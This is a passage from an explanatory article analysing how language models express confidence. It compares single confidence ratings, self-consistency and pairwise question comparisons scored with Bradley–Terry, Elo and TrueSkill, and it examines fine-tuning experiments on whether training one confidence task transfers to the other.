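Suppose a model compares each pair of three questions 30 times. Two are the ones about Australia and Henry I, and the third asks for the chemical symbol for tungsten.

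| Comparison | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Australia over tungsten | 20 of 30 | 2 to 1 |
| Tungsten over Henry I | 20 of 30 | 2 to 1 |
| Australia over Henry I | 24 of 30 | 4 to 1 |

If Australia has a score of 4, tungsten has 2 and Henry I has 1, the scores reproduce these results exactly, since 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) are both two thirds and 4/(4+1) is four fifths. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well. The natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1 give latent values $u$ of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

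Real choices rarely fit this neatly. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore look for the scores that make all the observed choices most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_{k}\log\frac{s_{w_k}}{s_{w_k}+s_{l_k}}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\log s_i)^2,$$

where $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the winner and loser of comparison $k$. The second term penalises extreme scores. Without it, a question that won every comparison would get an infinite score.

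The Elo system, familiar from chess, processes the comparisons one at a time. It predicts the result from the current ratings $r$,

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/K}},$$

and then adds $K(1-P)$ to the winner's rating, where $P$ is the predicted chance of that win, and subtracts the same amount from the loser's. An unexpected win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one. (The equation in the main text of the paper has the two ratings the wrong way round, which would make a higher-rated question less likely to win. The paper's algorithm has them in the order shown here.) With the default settings, every question starts at 1,000 and $K$ is 400, so a single comparison between two new questions moves them to 1,200 and 800. Elo would then give the winner a 91% chance in a rematch, which is a lot to conclude from one choice.

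*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Elo as a step-by-step way of fitting a logistic model like Bradley–Terry. Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so the guide recommends Bradley–Terry when all the results are available at once. TrueSkill, the third method, represents each question's score as a bell curve that narrows as results come in.

All three methods assume that the questions lie on a single scale, and they produce one even when the model's choices don't fit it. Shrivastava and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The question ranked last therefore scores 0 even if the model answered it correctly, so the scores can be used to rank answers but not to estimate how likely each one is to be right.

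### How much comparisons improve the ranking

The main measure in this experiment is not the ordinary AUC but selective classification AUC, the average accuracy of a model that withholds more and more of its least confident answers. If $A(c)$ is the accuracy of the most confident fraction $c$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{sel}}=\int_0^1 A(c)\,dc$$

If a model's four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, its accuracy is 100% for the top one, 100% for the top two, 67% for the top three and 75% for all four. Selective AUC is the average of these, about 85%. The best possible order would score 94%, and a random order would score 75% on average, the same as the model's accuracy. Selective AUC therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well it ranks its answers. The ordinary AUC for the same four answers is 0.67, because the wrong answer ranks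 below two of the three correct ones.

The table gives averages over the 14 datasets. For each model, the columns for comparisons use whichever of the three rating methods did best.

| Model | Selective AUC: single rating | Self-consistency prompting | Comparisons | Ordinary AUC: single rating | Self-consistency prompting | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
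| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Pairwise comparisons give a higher selective AUC than a single stated confidence number for every model. The gain averages 3.5 percentage points and ranges from 1.1 for Claude to 6.1 for Llama.

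Self-consistency prompting is a stronger baseline. The model answers each question 15 times and states a confidence each time, and the method combines the agreement among the answers with the stated confidences. (The self-consistency score of Steyvers and colleagues uses only the agreement.) Pairwise comparisons give a higher selective AUC than self-consistency prompting for four of the five models, and one 0.1 points lower for Claude. Gemini's result depends on the rating method, since Elo would have given 80.9%, slightly below self-consistency prompting.

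On ordinary AUC, comparisons do better only for Llama and Gemini. One possible reason is that self-consistency prompting can change the model's final answer, and any change in accuracy directly affects selective AUC. The two measures also weight mistakes differently, since a wrong answer at the very top of the ranking lowers accuracy at every level of $c$, while ordinary AUC gives every pair of answers the same weight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar reversal for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement among answers correlated better with correctness than stated confidence did (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.21), but stated confidence did better on a measure based on withholding answers. With so few questions, these differences were all within the margin of error.

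The advantage of comparisons also varied by subject. For Llama, they raised selective AUC on college chemistry from 58.5% to 75.1%. On CommonsenseQA, however, they scored 87.0%, below the 92.0% for self-consistency prompting. Asking GPT-4o to explain its choice before making it lowered the average slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%. The researchers found that GPT-4o sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

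### Better ranking from the same signal

Llama's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an ordinary AUC of 0.575, while comparisons of the same answers reached 0.856. This gap could reflect a separate signal, but a coarse readout of one latent confidence could also produce it, because tied ratings pull the AUC toward 0.5.

Repeating comparisons increases their advantage over direct ratings. In the earlier example of two questions that were both rated 0.9, a single comparison favoured the one with the higher latent value only about 55% of the time. If the noise were independent each time, a majority vote over 31 comparisons would favour it about 71% of the time. Tournament scores similarly pool many comparisons, whereas a direct rating comes from a single run. Consistent with this, Shrivastava and colleagues found that pairwise ranking's advantage over self-consistency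 prompting grew for Llama from 2.2 points with five calls per question to 4.9 with 15, with both methods given the same number of calls. For GPT-4o, the advantage stopped growing after ten calls, at 1.8 points.

A fairer test of whether comparisons draw on a different signal would average many stated numbers for each answer, or use the probabilities the model assigns to every possible number. Self-consistency prompting comes close to this and removes most of the gap in ordinary AUC for every model, but it also uses agreement among the answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the numbers alone. A separate signal would become more plausible if comparisons still predicted correctness better after researchers had extracted all the information in the numbers.

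*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reports that showing a model two options from the same question together gave better results overall than asking it to judge each one as true or false separately. Pairing also gave better results than a confidence rating from 0 to 10, but the rating was a written number and the paired method used the probabilities of the answer tokens, so this difference in readout may explain much of the gap. Pairing might still help by giving the model a reference point, which is also how Shrivastava and colleagues explain their results. A reference point can make a latent confidence signal easier to read without adding a second signal.

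Newer models may have less to gain. Stated confidence had a higher AUC in every model Dai and Wang tested than in any of the five models here, though the questions were different.

### Choosing without seeing the answers

In the main experiment, the prompt contained the model's answers to both questions. To measure how much the answers helped, Shrivastava and colleagues removed them and asked GPT-4o which question was more difficult. They computed scores as before, ranking the easier questions higher. Average selective AUC fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for direct ratings, where GPT-4o did answer the questions.

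The researchers conclude that GPT-4o compares questions considerably more reliably when it has access to its own answers. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma stores a confidence value just after its answer. But the prompt's wording also changed when the answers were removed. The new prompt was "Here are two questions. Which question is more difficult?" It doesn't mention GPT-4o's own chance of success, so GPT-4o may have judged how hard the questions are for people in general. This could explain part of the 5.3-point drop.

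A random ranking would score the same as GPT-4o's accuracy, so only the part of the remaining 81.9% above that accuracy is useful information. If GPT-4o answered 75% of the questions correctly, for example, the difficulty judgements would have added about seven points.

The comparison task of Steyvers and colleagues falls between these two versions, because the model is asked about its confidence but has not yet answered the questions. A model that does well on it may be judging little more than which questions are hard.

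### Circular preferences

Stated numbers can never form a circle. If one answer gets 0.95, another 0.85 and a third 0.65, the first must outrank the third. Pairwise choices have no such constraint. Suppose the model picks Australia over tungsten in 20 of 30 comparisons and tungsten over Henry I in 20 of 30, as before, but now also picks Henry I over Australia in 20 of 30. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between two latent values, so these results would require

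$$u_A-u_T=\ln 2,\qquad u_T-u_H=\ln 2,\qquad u_H-u_A=\ln 2.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to about 2.08, so no set of values can satisfy all three equations. The best fit gives all three questions the same score and predicts 15 wins out of 30 for every pair, which hides the pattern.

A circle that persisted over many comparisons would count against the shared-signal hypothesis, because no single value per question could produce both the choices and the stated numbers. A circle that appears when each pair is compared only once is much weaker evidence. With the original scores of 4, 2 and 1, noise alone would produce one about 18% of the time, and choosing by coin toss would produce one 25% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular preferences, but they paired questions at random and rarely repeated a pair, so their data can't distinguish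 lasting circles from noise.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a more formal test that researchers could apply to confidence. The test checks whether a model's repeated choices among seven moral principles fit one fixed order. In every pair, the model must choose the higher-ranked principle at least half the time, or at least 90% of the time in a stricter version. The choices in the Bradley–Terry example pass the weaker version but fail the stricter one, and the circular choices fail both. Any order that passes can be written as a function $u$, so the test shows whether a single latent scale could explain the choices. Passing would not show that the network computes such a scale or that its stated confidence depends on it.

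Circles can also arise when a model switches between several consistent rankings. For example, a model might rank the questions Australia, tungsten, Henry I in a third of its runs; tungsten, Henry I, Australia in another third; and Henry I, Australia, tungsten in the rest. Together, these rankings produce the circular result above, with every pair splitting 20 to 10. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of rankings to the choices of seven models on four tasks. A mixture often explained the inconsistencies better than a single ranking with noise.

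These were value judgements and preferences, which may have no single right order. Confidence comparisons all concern the chance of being correct, so a single ranking should be more likely to fit them. If a mixture of rankings still fitted them better, that would support the view that several partly overlapping signals contribute to the choice. Topic familiarity might dominate in some runs and the plausibility of the answer in others.

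Choices about correctness can be inconsistent too. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026), a model compared pairs of candidate answers to a TriviaQA question about which snooker player was known as "The Grinder" and picked the one more likely to be correct. Many of its choices contradicted each other. The paper suggests hallucination as a cause, but noise could produce the same pattern if the candidates seemed about equally likely. The model was also comparing answers to a single question, so it didn't have to weigh its knowledge of one subject against another.

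### What forced choice removes, and what it leaves

People's confidence ratings can also be hard to compare. *Visual Confidence* (Mamassian, 2016) explains that some participants use only the top of a rating scale while others spread their ratings evenly, so the same rating can mean different things. Confidence forced choice avoids the scale by asking participants to pick the decision they are surer of. If the decisions they pick are more accurate than the ones they reject, they have some knowledge of their own performance.

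*Confidence Forced-Choice and Other Metaperceptual Tasks* (Mamassian, 2020) describes the method as disregarding bias in overall confidence and isolating how well people tell good decisions from bad ones. The mathematical model in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2022) shows why. In that model, an overconfident person multiplies the evidence for both decisions by the same factor, so the larger value stays larger and the choice doesn't change. The same holds for a language model that inflates all its stated numbers, because the comparison doesn't use the function $g$.

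Mamassian and de Gardelle also define confidence unusually, as a person's estimate of the probability that they would make the same decision again. Under this definition, someone who falls for a visual illusion every time can be highly confident without being overconfident. AUCc applies a similar standard to language models. A model that answered "Kent" in all ten runs would get credit for choosing the question about Henry I over one with less consistent answers, even though "Kent" is wrong.

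Forced choice introduces a bias of its own, because some people tend to favour the first or the second decision regardless of their confidence. Mamassian and de Gardelle represent this with a constant $\gamma$, which in the notation used for language models gives the rule

$$\text{choose }q_1\text{ if }\;u(q_1)-u(q_2)+\gamma+\varepsilon>0,$$

where $q_1$ is the question that comes first. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the noise is logistic. If one question's latent value is 2.5 higher than the other's, the model picks it 95% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. If the difference is only 0.2, the figures are 67% and 43%, so the order decides which question usually wins.

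*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that when language models judge which of two texts is better, position bias is strongest if the texts are close in quality. It also describes research in which words such as "more" and "less" pushed models' answers to comparative maths problems toward the word in the question. A prompt that asks for the question with "higher" confidence might have a similar effect. Asking which question the model is less sure of would test this, because the model should pick the other question in every pair if its choice depends only on $u$.

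The order of the options can matter much more than random variation between runs. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, repeating 493 identical comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study the model favored the statement shown second, and in the other it had almost no overall preference for either position. The scores computed from the two orders still correlated at 0.982, because most of the effect averaged out over many comparisons.

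The tournament used by Shrivastava and colleagues probably benefits from the same averaging. In their algorithm, each question comes first in its own 15 pairings and second when it is a random opponent, so a constant preference for one position should largely cancel. It doesn't cancel in measures based on single comparisons, such as AUCa. Assigning questions to Q1 and Q2 at random prevents the bias from favouring one kind of question, but the bias still causes wrong choices on close pairs.

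Two papers on language models as judges address the problem more directly by presenting every pair in both orders. *SCOPE* (2026) combines the model's preference probabilities from the two orders and treats disagreement between them as a sign of bias. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if it holds in both orders and otherwise picks a winner at random. It also lets the judge report no preference, because forcing a choice between two equally good options adds noise. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that future confidence comparisons allow ties when the model is equally sure of both questions.

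Presenting both orders can't correct overconfidence that affects one kind of question more than another. In *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, twelve participants compared their confidence in decisions made with only central vision and decisions made with only peripheral vision. They felt equally confident in the two when they performed better with central vision, so they were relatively overconfident about their peripheral vision. Their choices still followed their performance within each condition, so they weren't just choosing according to how much of the picture was visible.

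Language models may also be more overconfident in some subjects than in others. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages and found more overconfidence in rare languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, than in common ones, both in stated confidence and in scores from pairwise choices. The pairwise result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers rescaled those scores to run from 0 to 1 and then subtracted the model's accuracy. A score of 0.5 is the midpoint of that scale, not a 50% chance of being right. If the average scores for most languages fall near the middle, they will exceed accuracy where the model does badly and fall below it where the model does well, regardless of its confidence. A better test would use the choices directly and check whether a model picks a COBOL question it gets wrong over a Python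 question it gets right more often than it makes the opposite mistake.

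## Training on one confidence task and testing on the other

Steyvers and colleagues tested for a shared signal by fine-tuning some copies of a model only to rate their confidence in single answers and others only to compare their confidence between questions, then testing the copies on both tasks. Both kinds of training use labels derived from the model's self-consistency, so a copy that learned to estimate self-consistency in one task would have learned what the other requires.

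### From ten samples to two kinds of label

The researchers first measure the original model's self-consistency on each question and use it as the question's consistency score $s$. They take the most frequent of the ten answers as the target answer. Suppose the ten answers to the question about Henry I are "Kent" four times, "Yorkshire" three times, "Hampshire" twice and "Wiltshire" once. The target answer is "Kent" and the score is 0.4. "Kent" is wrong, but the researchers keep it because they want to teach the model how reliable its answers are without teaching it new ones.

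A score of 0.4 does not mean that the answer has a 40% chance of being right, since a model can make the same mistake many times. On MMLU-PRO, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, answers with a score of 0.8 might be right only 35% of the time. For the rating task, the researchers therefore replace each score with $a(s)$, the accuracy of all the questions in the dataset that have the same score, and add a little random noise:

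$$\hat c=a(s)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim U(-0.05,\,0.05)$$

Suppose 25% of the trivia questions with a score of 0.4 have a correct target answer, and the noise for this question is 0.03. The target confidence is then 0.28, and the model learns to reply "The answer is Kent and my confidence score is 0.28". The original model rated "Kent" at 0.85 in the earlier example, so training would cut its stated confidence by about two thirds. For the question about Australia, suppose all ten samples are "Canberra", 90% of questions with a perfect score have a correct target answer, and the noise is −0.02. The target confidence is then 0.88.

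The noise prevents the model from memorising a short list of numbers. Ten samples allow only ten scores, from 0.1 to 1.0, so without the noise each dataset would have at most ten target values. (The paper counts eleven, but a score of 0 is impossible because the most frequent answer always matches at least one sample.) In an ablation, the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini without the noise, and its ratings clustered around those few values. With the noise, it used more distinct numbers, which should mean fewer ties.

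The drawback is that the noise puts some labels in the wrong order. If accuracy is 25% for questions scored 0.4 and 30% for questions scored 0.5, the noise reverses the order of their labels one time in eight.

Comparison labels don't need the conversion to accuracy or the noise. The researchers pair two questions with different scores and make the one with the higher score the target. If Q1 is the question about Henry I, with a score of 0.4, and Q2 is the one about Australia, with a score of 1.0, the model learns to reply only "The answer is Q2", without answering either question. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 1.0 would get the same label, so the label doesn't show how far apart the scores are.

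As long as accuracy rises with the consistency score, both sets of labels rank questions in the same order, apart from the noise. Whether a particular answer is correct doesn't affect its comparison label, and it affects the rating label only slightly, because that answer is one of many that determine the accuracy for its consistency score.

### Models, datasets and scoring

The researchers fine-tuned rating-only, comparison-only and joint versions of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They trained and tested on separate questions from three datasets, and used three other datasets only for testing.

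| Dataset | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | College-level multiple choice, mostly with ten options | Training and testing |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | Training and testing |
| TriviaQA | Short-answer trivia | Training and testing |
| TruthfulQA | A true statement against a popular misconception | Testing only |
| MetaMedQA | Medical cases with six options, including "I don't know" | Testing only |
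| LegalBench | Multiple-choice questions from 25 legal reasoning tasks | Testing only |

Training on the rating task used 2,000 questions each from MMLU-PRO and GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA, while training on the comparison task used 2,000 pairs from each dataset. Some versions were trained on a single dataset, but all the tests of transfer between tasks used versions trained on the three datasets combined. GPT-4.1-mini was trained for ten epochs and Llama for five, on different commercial services, so a difference between the two models could partly reflect how they were trained.

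The training and test sets contain more unreliable answers than the original datasets. Both models often give the same answer to a question ten times out of ten, and the researchers discarded many of these questions to even out the distribution of consistency scores. This reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answers from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA and from 46% to 23% on GSM8K. Even 46% is low for school arithmetic, perhaps because the model had to answer with only an integer. The researchers did not filter the three held-out datasets this way.

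The paper scores comparisons with AUCc and AUCa, but it defines AUCc in two ways. The introduction refers to the question for which the model "previously has assigned a higher confidence", which, read literally, would test whether a model's choices agree with its stated confidence. The formula in the Methods section instead uses self-consistency scores and counts only pairs whose scores differ. AUCc therefore can't show whether choices and stated confidence agree, because a model could score well on it even if the two contradicted each other.

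AUCa is noisier because fewer pairs count toward it. GPT-4.1-mini answers 21% of GSM8K questions correctly, so only about a third of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The set of pairs that count also changes whenever training changes the model's answers.

The researchers used a paired bootstrap to judge whether a change was larger than expected by chance. They drew 1,000 random samples of the test questions or pairs, with repeats allowed, recalculated the change for each sample, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This interval accounts for variation in which questions or pairs were in the test, but not for how much the outcome would vary if they trained the same model again.

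### Gains on the trained task

Direct training worked for both tasks. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on the task and dataset in question.

| Dataset | Rating AUC | Rating ECE | AUCc | AUCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.61 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

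The model's accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in the three rating tests, so the higher AUCs reflect better confidence ratings, not better answers. Llama's rating AUC also rose, from 0.62 to 0.83 on GSM8K but only from 0.73 to 0.74 on TriviaQA. Its AUCc on MMLU-PRO rose from 0.55 to 0.77.

The fall in GSM8K's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 looks larger than it would on the full dataset. GPT-4.1-mini answered 21% of the questions correctly, so its average stated confidence must have been about 0.96 to produce an ECE of 0.75. If the researchers had kept all the questions, 46% of the answers would have been correct, and the same average confidence would have exceeded accuracy by about 0.5.

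The AUC gains are easier to interpret. The consistency scores separate GPT-4.1-mini's correct and incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.71 on the MMLU-PRO test set, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA. After training, a rating from a single run comes close to these values on MMLU-PRO and GSM8K and exceeds the value on TriviaQA. The trained model's rating therefore gives most of the information about correctness that the researchers could otherwise get only from ten runs.

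Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons on GSM8K already contained information that its ratings did not, with an AUCa of 0.75 against an AUC of 0.53 for the ratings. Training on the rating task then raised the ratings' AUC to 0.76. AUCa and AUC are not strictly comparable, because the comparison test leaves out pairs with equal consistency, which are probably harder to tell apart. Still, one would expect these results if the model already had a usable signal that its ratings expressed too coarsely, and training improved how the ratings expressed it.

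Comparison training raised AUCc more than AUCa on all three datasets, as expected when the labels come from self-consistency. Steyvers and colleagues also argue that the model is better at identifying which question it answers more consistently than which one it answers correctly, and they take this as a sign that its confidence is based on sampling variability. But on TriviaQA, AUCa was higher than AUCc both before and after training, so the final scores don't consistently support the claimed difference.

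The researchers also checked whether the order of the questions affected the choices. Across the tests of comparison training on GPT-4.1-mini, the original model picked the first question 55% of the time and the trained versions 54%, while the correct choice was balanced between the two positions. This rules out a strong overall preference for one position, but not opposite preferences on different datasets, which would cancel in the average, or a bias that mainly affects close pairs.

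### Transfer to held-out datasets

Both skills generalized to new subjects. On the three held-out datasets, rating-only training raised GPT-4.1-mini's rating AUC by 0.05 on average, and comparison-only training raised its AUCc by 0.07.

Neither kind of training had the same effect on the other task. The next table compares the original model with versions trained on all three training datasets.

| Model and dataset | Rating AUC: original | Comparison-trained | Rating-trained | AUCc: original | Rating-trained | Comparison-trained |
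|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

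For GPT-4.1-mini, comparison training changed the rating AUC by −0.02 across the three datasets, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.01. The top of the interval is about a fifth of the gain from training on ratings directly, so there were probably enough test questions to detect a sizeable benefit.

In the other direction, training on ratings lowered AUCc by 0.02 (interval 0.01 to 0.04), so the choices followed self-consistency slightly less well than before. Most of the drop comes from LegalBench, where AUCc fell from 0.55 to 0.50, which is chance level.

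After comparison training, the AUC of Llama's ratings fell by 0.05 on TruthfulQA and rose by 0.04 on MetaMedQA. The rise was statistically significant in the researchers' test, but training on ratings raised AUC on MetaMedQA by 0.17.

Comparison training hardly improved calibration. Steyvers and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising because comparison labels contain no confidence numbers. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE rose slightly on TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA. It fell from 0.33 to 0.27 on LegalBench, but the model's accuracy there also rose from 58% to 66%. Higher accuracy alone narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, even if its ratings don't change.

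The AUCa results for the rating-trained version of GPT-4.1-mini are less uniform. AUCa fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA, but rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on MetaMedQA and from 0.70 to 0.74 on LegalBench. The MetaMedQA increase was statistically significant and more than half as large as the one from comparison training, which raised AUCa to 0.80. The paper reports no meaningful improvement on either measure and does not address this increase. It may reflect real transfer, but AUCc stayed at 0.67 on MetaMedQA, and Llama's AUCa did not change on that dataset.

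Even on the rating task, rating training did not improve calibration on every held-out dataset. On TruthfulQA, it worsened ECE from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama. Both models answer about 80% of these questions correctly, far more than in the filtered training sets, so they had probably learned to state confidence that was too low for this easier dataset. Their AUCs did not fall, which shows how a model's stated confidence can still rank answers on a new subject when it is poorly calibrated there.

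### Exceptions on familiar datasets

The paper's supplement repeats the cross-task tests on new questions from the three datasets used in training. On these questions, some of GPT-4.1-mini's scores did improve.

| Model and dataset | Rating AUC: original | Comparison-trained | Rating-trained | AUCc: original | Rating-trained | Comparison-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-PRO | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
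| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-PRO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The clearest exception is MMLU-PRO, where comparison training raised GPT-4.1-mini's rating AUC from 0.52 to 0.60, a statistically significant increase. Training on ratings raised it to 0.67, so comparison training produced about half as much gain, even though it included no confidence numbers. The model's accuracy on these questions stayed at 30%. The AUC also rose on GSM8K and TriviaQA, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

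A second measure in the revised supplement, answer-level meta-information, makes the improvement look smaller. It measures how much information the confidence values contain about whether answers are correct. On MMLU-PRO, it rose from 0.00 to 0.01 after comparison training and to 0.07 after rating training. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after comparison training and to 0.30 after rating training. Comparison training therefore produced about a seventh of the gain from rating training on MMLU-PRO and about a fifth on TriviaQA.

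The one notable effect of rating training on GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons was a significant rise in AUCc on GSM8K, from 0.61 to 0.66, against 0.74 for the comparison-trained version. Its AUCa fell from 0.75 to 0.68, but not significantly. The model became better at picking the problem it answers consistently and, if anything, worse at picking the one it gets right. The labels reward self-consistency, so the AUCc gain could be evidence of limited transfer, but it would be of little use to someone deciding which of two problems to trust the model with.

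Training on ratings greatly improved Llama's ratings but showed almost no sign of transferring to comparisons. It changed Llama's AUCc by at most 0.01 on each of the six datasets. The increases on MMLU-PRO and TruthfulQA were statistically significant, but with about 1,000 pairs per dataset, a change that small can be significant only if most of the individual choices stayed the same.

Training GPT-4.1-mini to rate its confidence on GSM8K alone raised its rating AUC on MMLU-PRO to 0.62, slightly above the 0.60 it reached after comparison training on all three datasets. So for ratings on MMLU-PRO, training on a different task helped about as much as training on a different subject.

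Comparison training on a single dataset also generalised poorly. In six tests, GPT-4.1-mini was trained on comparisons from one dataset and tested on comparisons from another, such as arithmetic problems and then trivia questions. AUCc did not change significantly in any of them. Only training on all three datasets led to reliable gains on new ones. A model trained only on arithmetic comparisons may have learned which features mark a hard arithmetic problem instead of a general way to judge its confidence. This would also limit transfer to ratings, even if the two tasks rely on the same signal.

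This may be why the positive results are mostly on familiar datasets. Comparison training on MMLU-PRO could teach GPT-4.1-mini to recognise the kinds of MMLU-PRO questions on which its answers vary, and it could use this when rating its confidence on similar questions. Medical or legal questions might lack the cues it learned to recognise.

### Training on both tasks together

Steyvers and colleagues also trained versions of both models on ratings and comparisons together. They measured the benefit on the three held-out datasets by comparing these versions with the ones trained only on the task being tested.

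| Model | Rating AUC: rating-only | Joint | AUCc: comparison-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Joint training improved ratings in both models. It also improved comparisons in GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama scored lower on comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone. Llama's joint version was still much better at comparisons than the original model, which had an average AUCc of about 0.57 on these datasets.

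The results behind these averages varied widely by dataset. About two thirds of GPT-4.1-mini's gain in AUCc came from LegalBench, where the score was 0.58 after comparison training and 0.71 after joint training. The gain was only 0.03 on TruthfulQA and 0.03 on MetaMedQA. In Llama, joint training raised the rating AUC from 0.71 to 0.75 on MetaMedQA and from 0.64 to 0.71 on LegalBench. But it lowered the rating AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.67 to 0.63, slightly below the original model's 0.66.

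Joint training helped GPT-4.1-mini only on unfamiliar subjects. On new questions from the three training datasets, the joint version's rating AUCs were within 0.01 of the rating-only version's, and its AUCc scores were within 0.02 of the comparison-only version's. Adding the second task seems to have made the model rely less on cues specific to those datasets.

That could happen if joint training leads the model to use one estimate for both tasks, or simply because joint training provides more varied examples, and perhaps more of them. If the joint version was trained on the full training sets for both tasks, it saw roughly twice as many examples as either single-task version. The researchers connect the result to evidence that models generalise better from larger and more diverse training data. A fairer comparison would keep the number of examples the same and replace the second confidence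 task with unrelated training, or with more examples of the first task from other subjects.

### "Distinct metacognitive routines"

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn to rate and to compare confidence as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. The main reason is that comparison training did not improve discrimination, which is how well the model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. They found this more surprising than the lack of change in calibration, which they had expected. If the training had improved a latent confidence that the ratings also use, discrimination should have improved even without any practice in choosing numbers.

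Steyvers and colleagues state this result more strongly in the abstract than in the results section. The abstract of their paper, first posted on 30 September 2025, says that rating training "does not transfer to pairwise comparison, and vice versa". In the results section, they write that models "do not reliably transfer" their improvements, and they describe transfer in Llama as "limited". The more cautious wording fits the supplement better, given GPT-4.1-mini's higher rating AUC on MMLU-PRO and higher AUCc on GSM8K.

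The authors propose that training on both tasks pushes a model toward "partially shared uncertainty representations", which would mean that the routines are separate when a model learns them separately but can overlap when it learns them together. Llama's lower AUCc after joint training doesn't fit this well, and the authors acknowledge that the effect may depend on a model's architecture or training data. Without measurements inside the network, this explanation of the scores also remains a hypothesis.

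The word "learned" matters in the paper's conclusion because fine-tuning shows what a model acquires from a few thousand examples. The model might learn a new way to read out the underlying signal for one task without changing the signal itself. The other task would then not improve, even if both tasks had relied on a single latent confidence from the start. This would explain why Llama's choices barely changed after rating training, but so would two wholly separate signals.

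These transfer results come from two models and one pair of tasks. The revised supplement adds consistency scores for a third model, Qwen3 VL 30B. The scores separate its correct and incorrect answers well enough to provide useful training labels, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on the filtered test sets, but they don't show whether training on one task would help Qwen3 with the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* starts from the opposite hypothesis, that an existing self-evaluation signal feeds both confidence reports and decisions to delegate a question, and tests it in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

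## What transfer and its absence can prove

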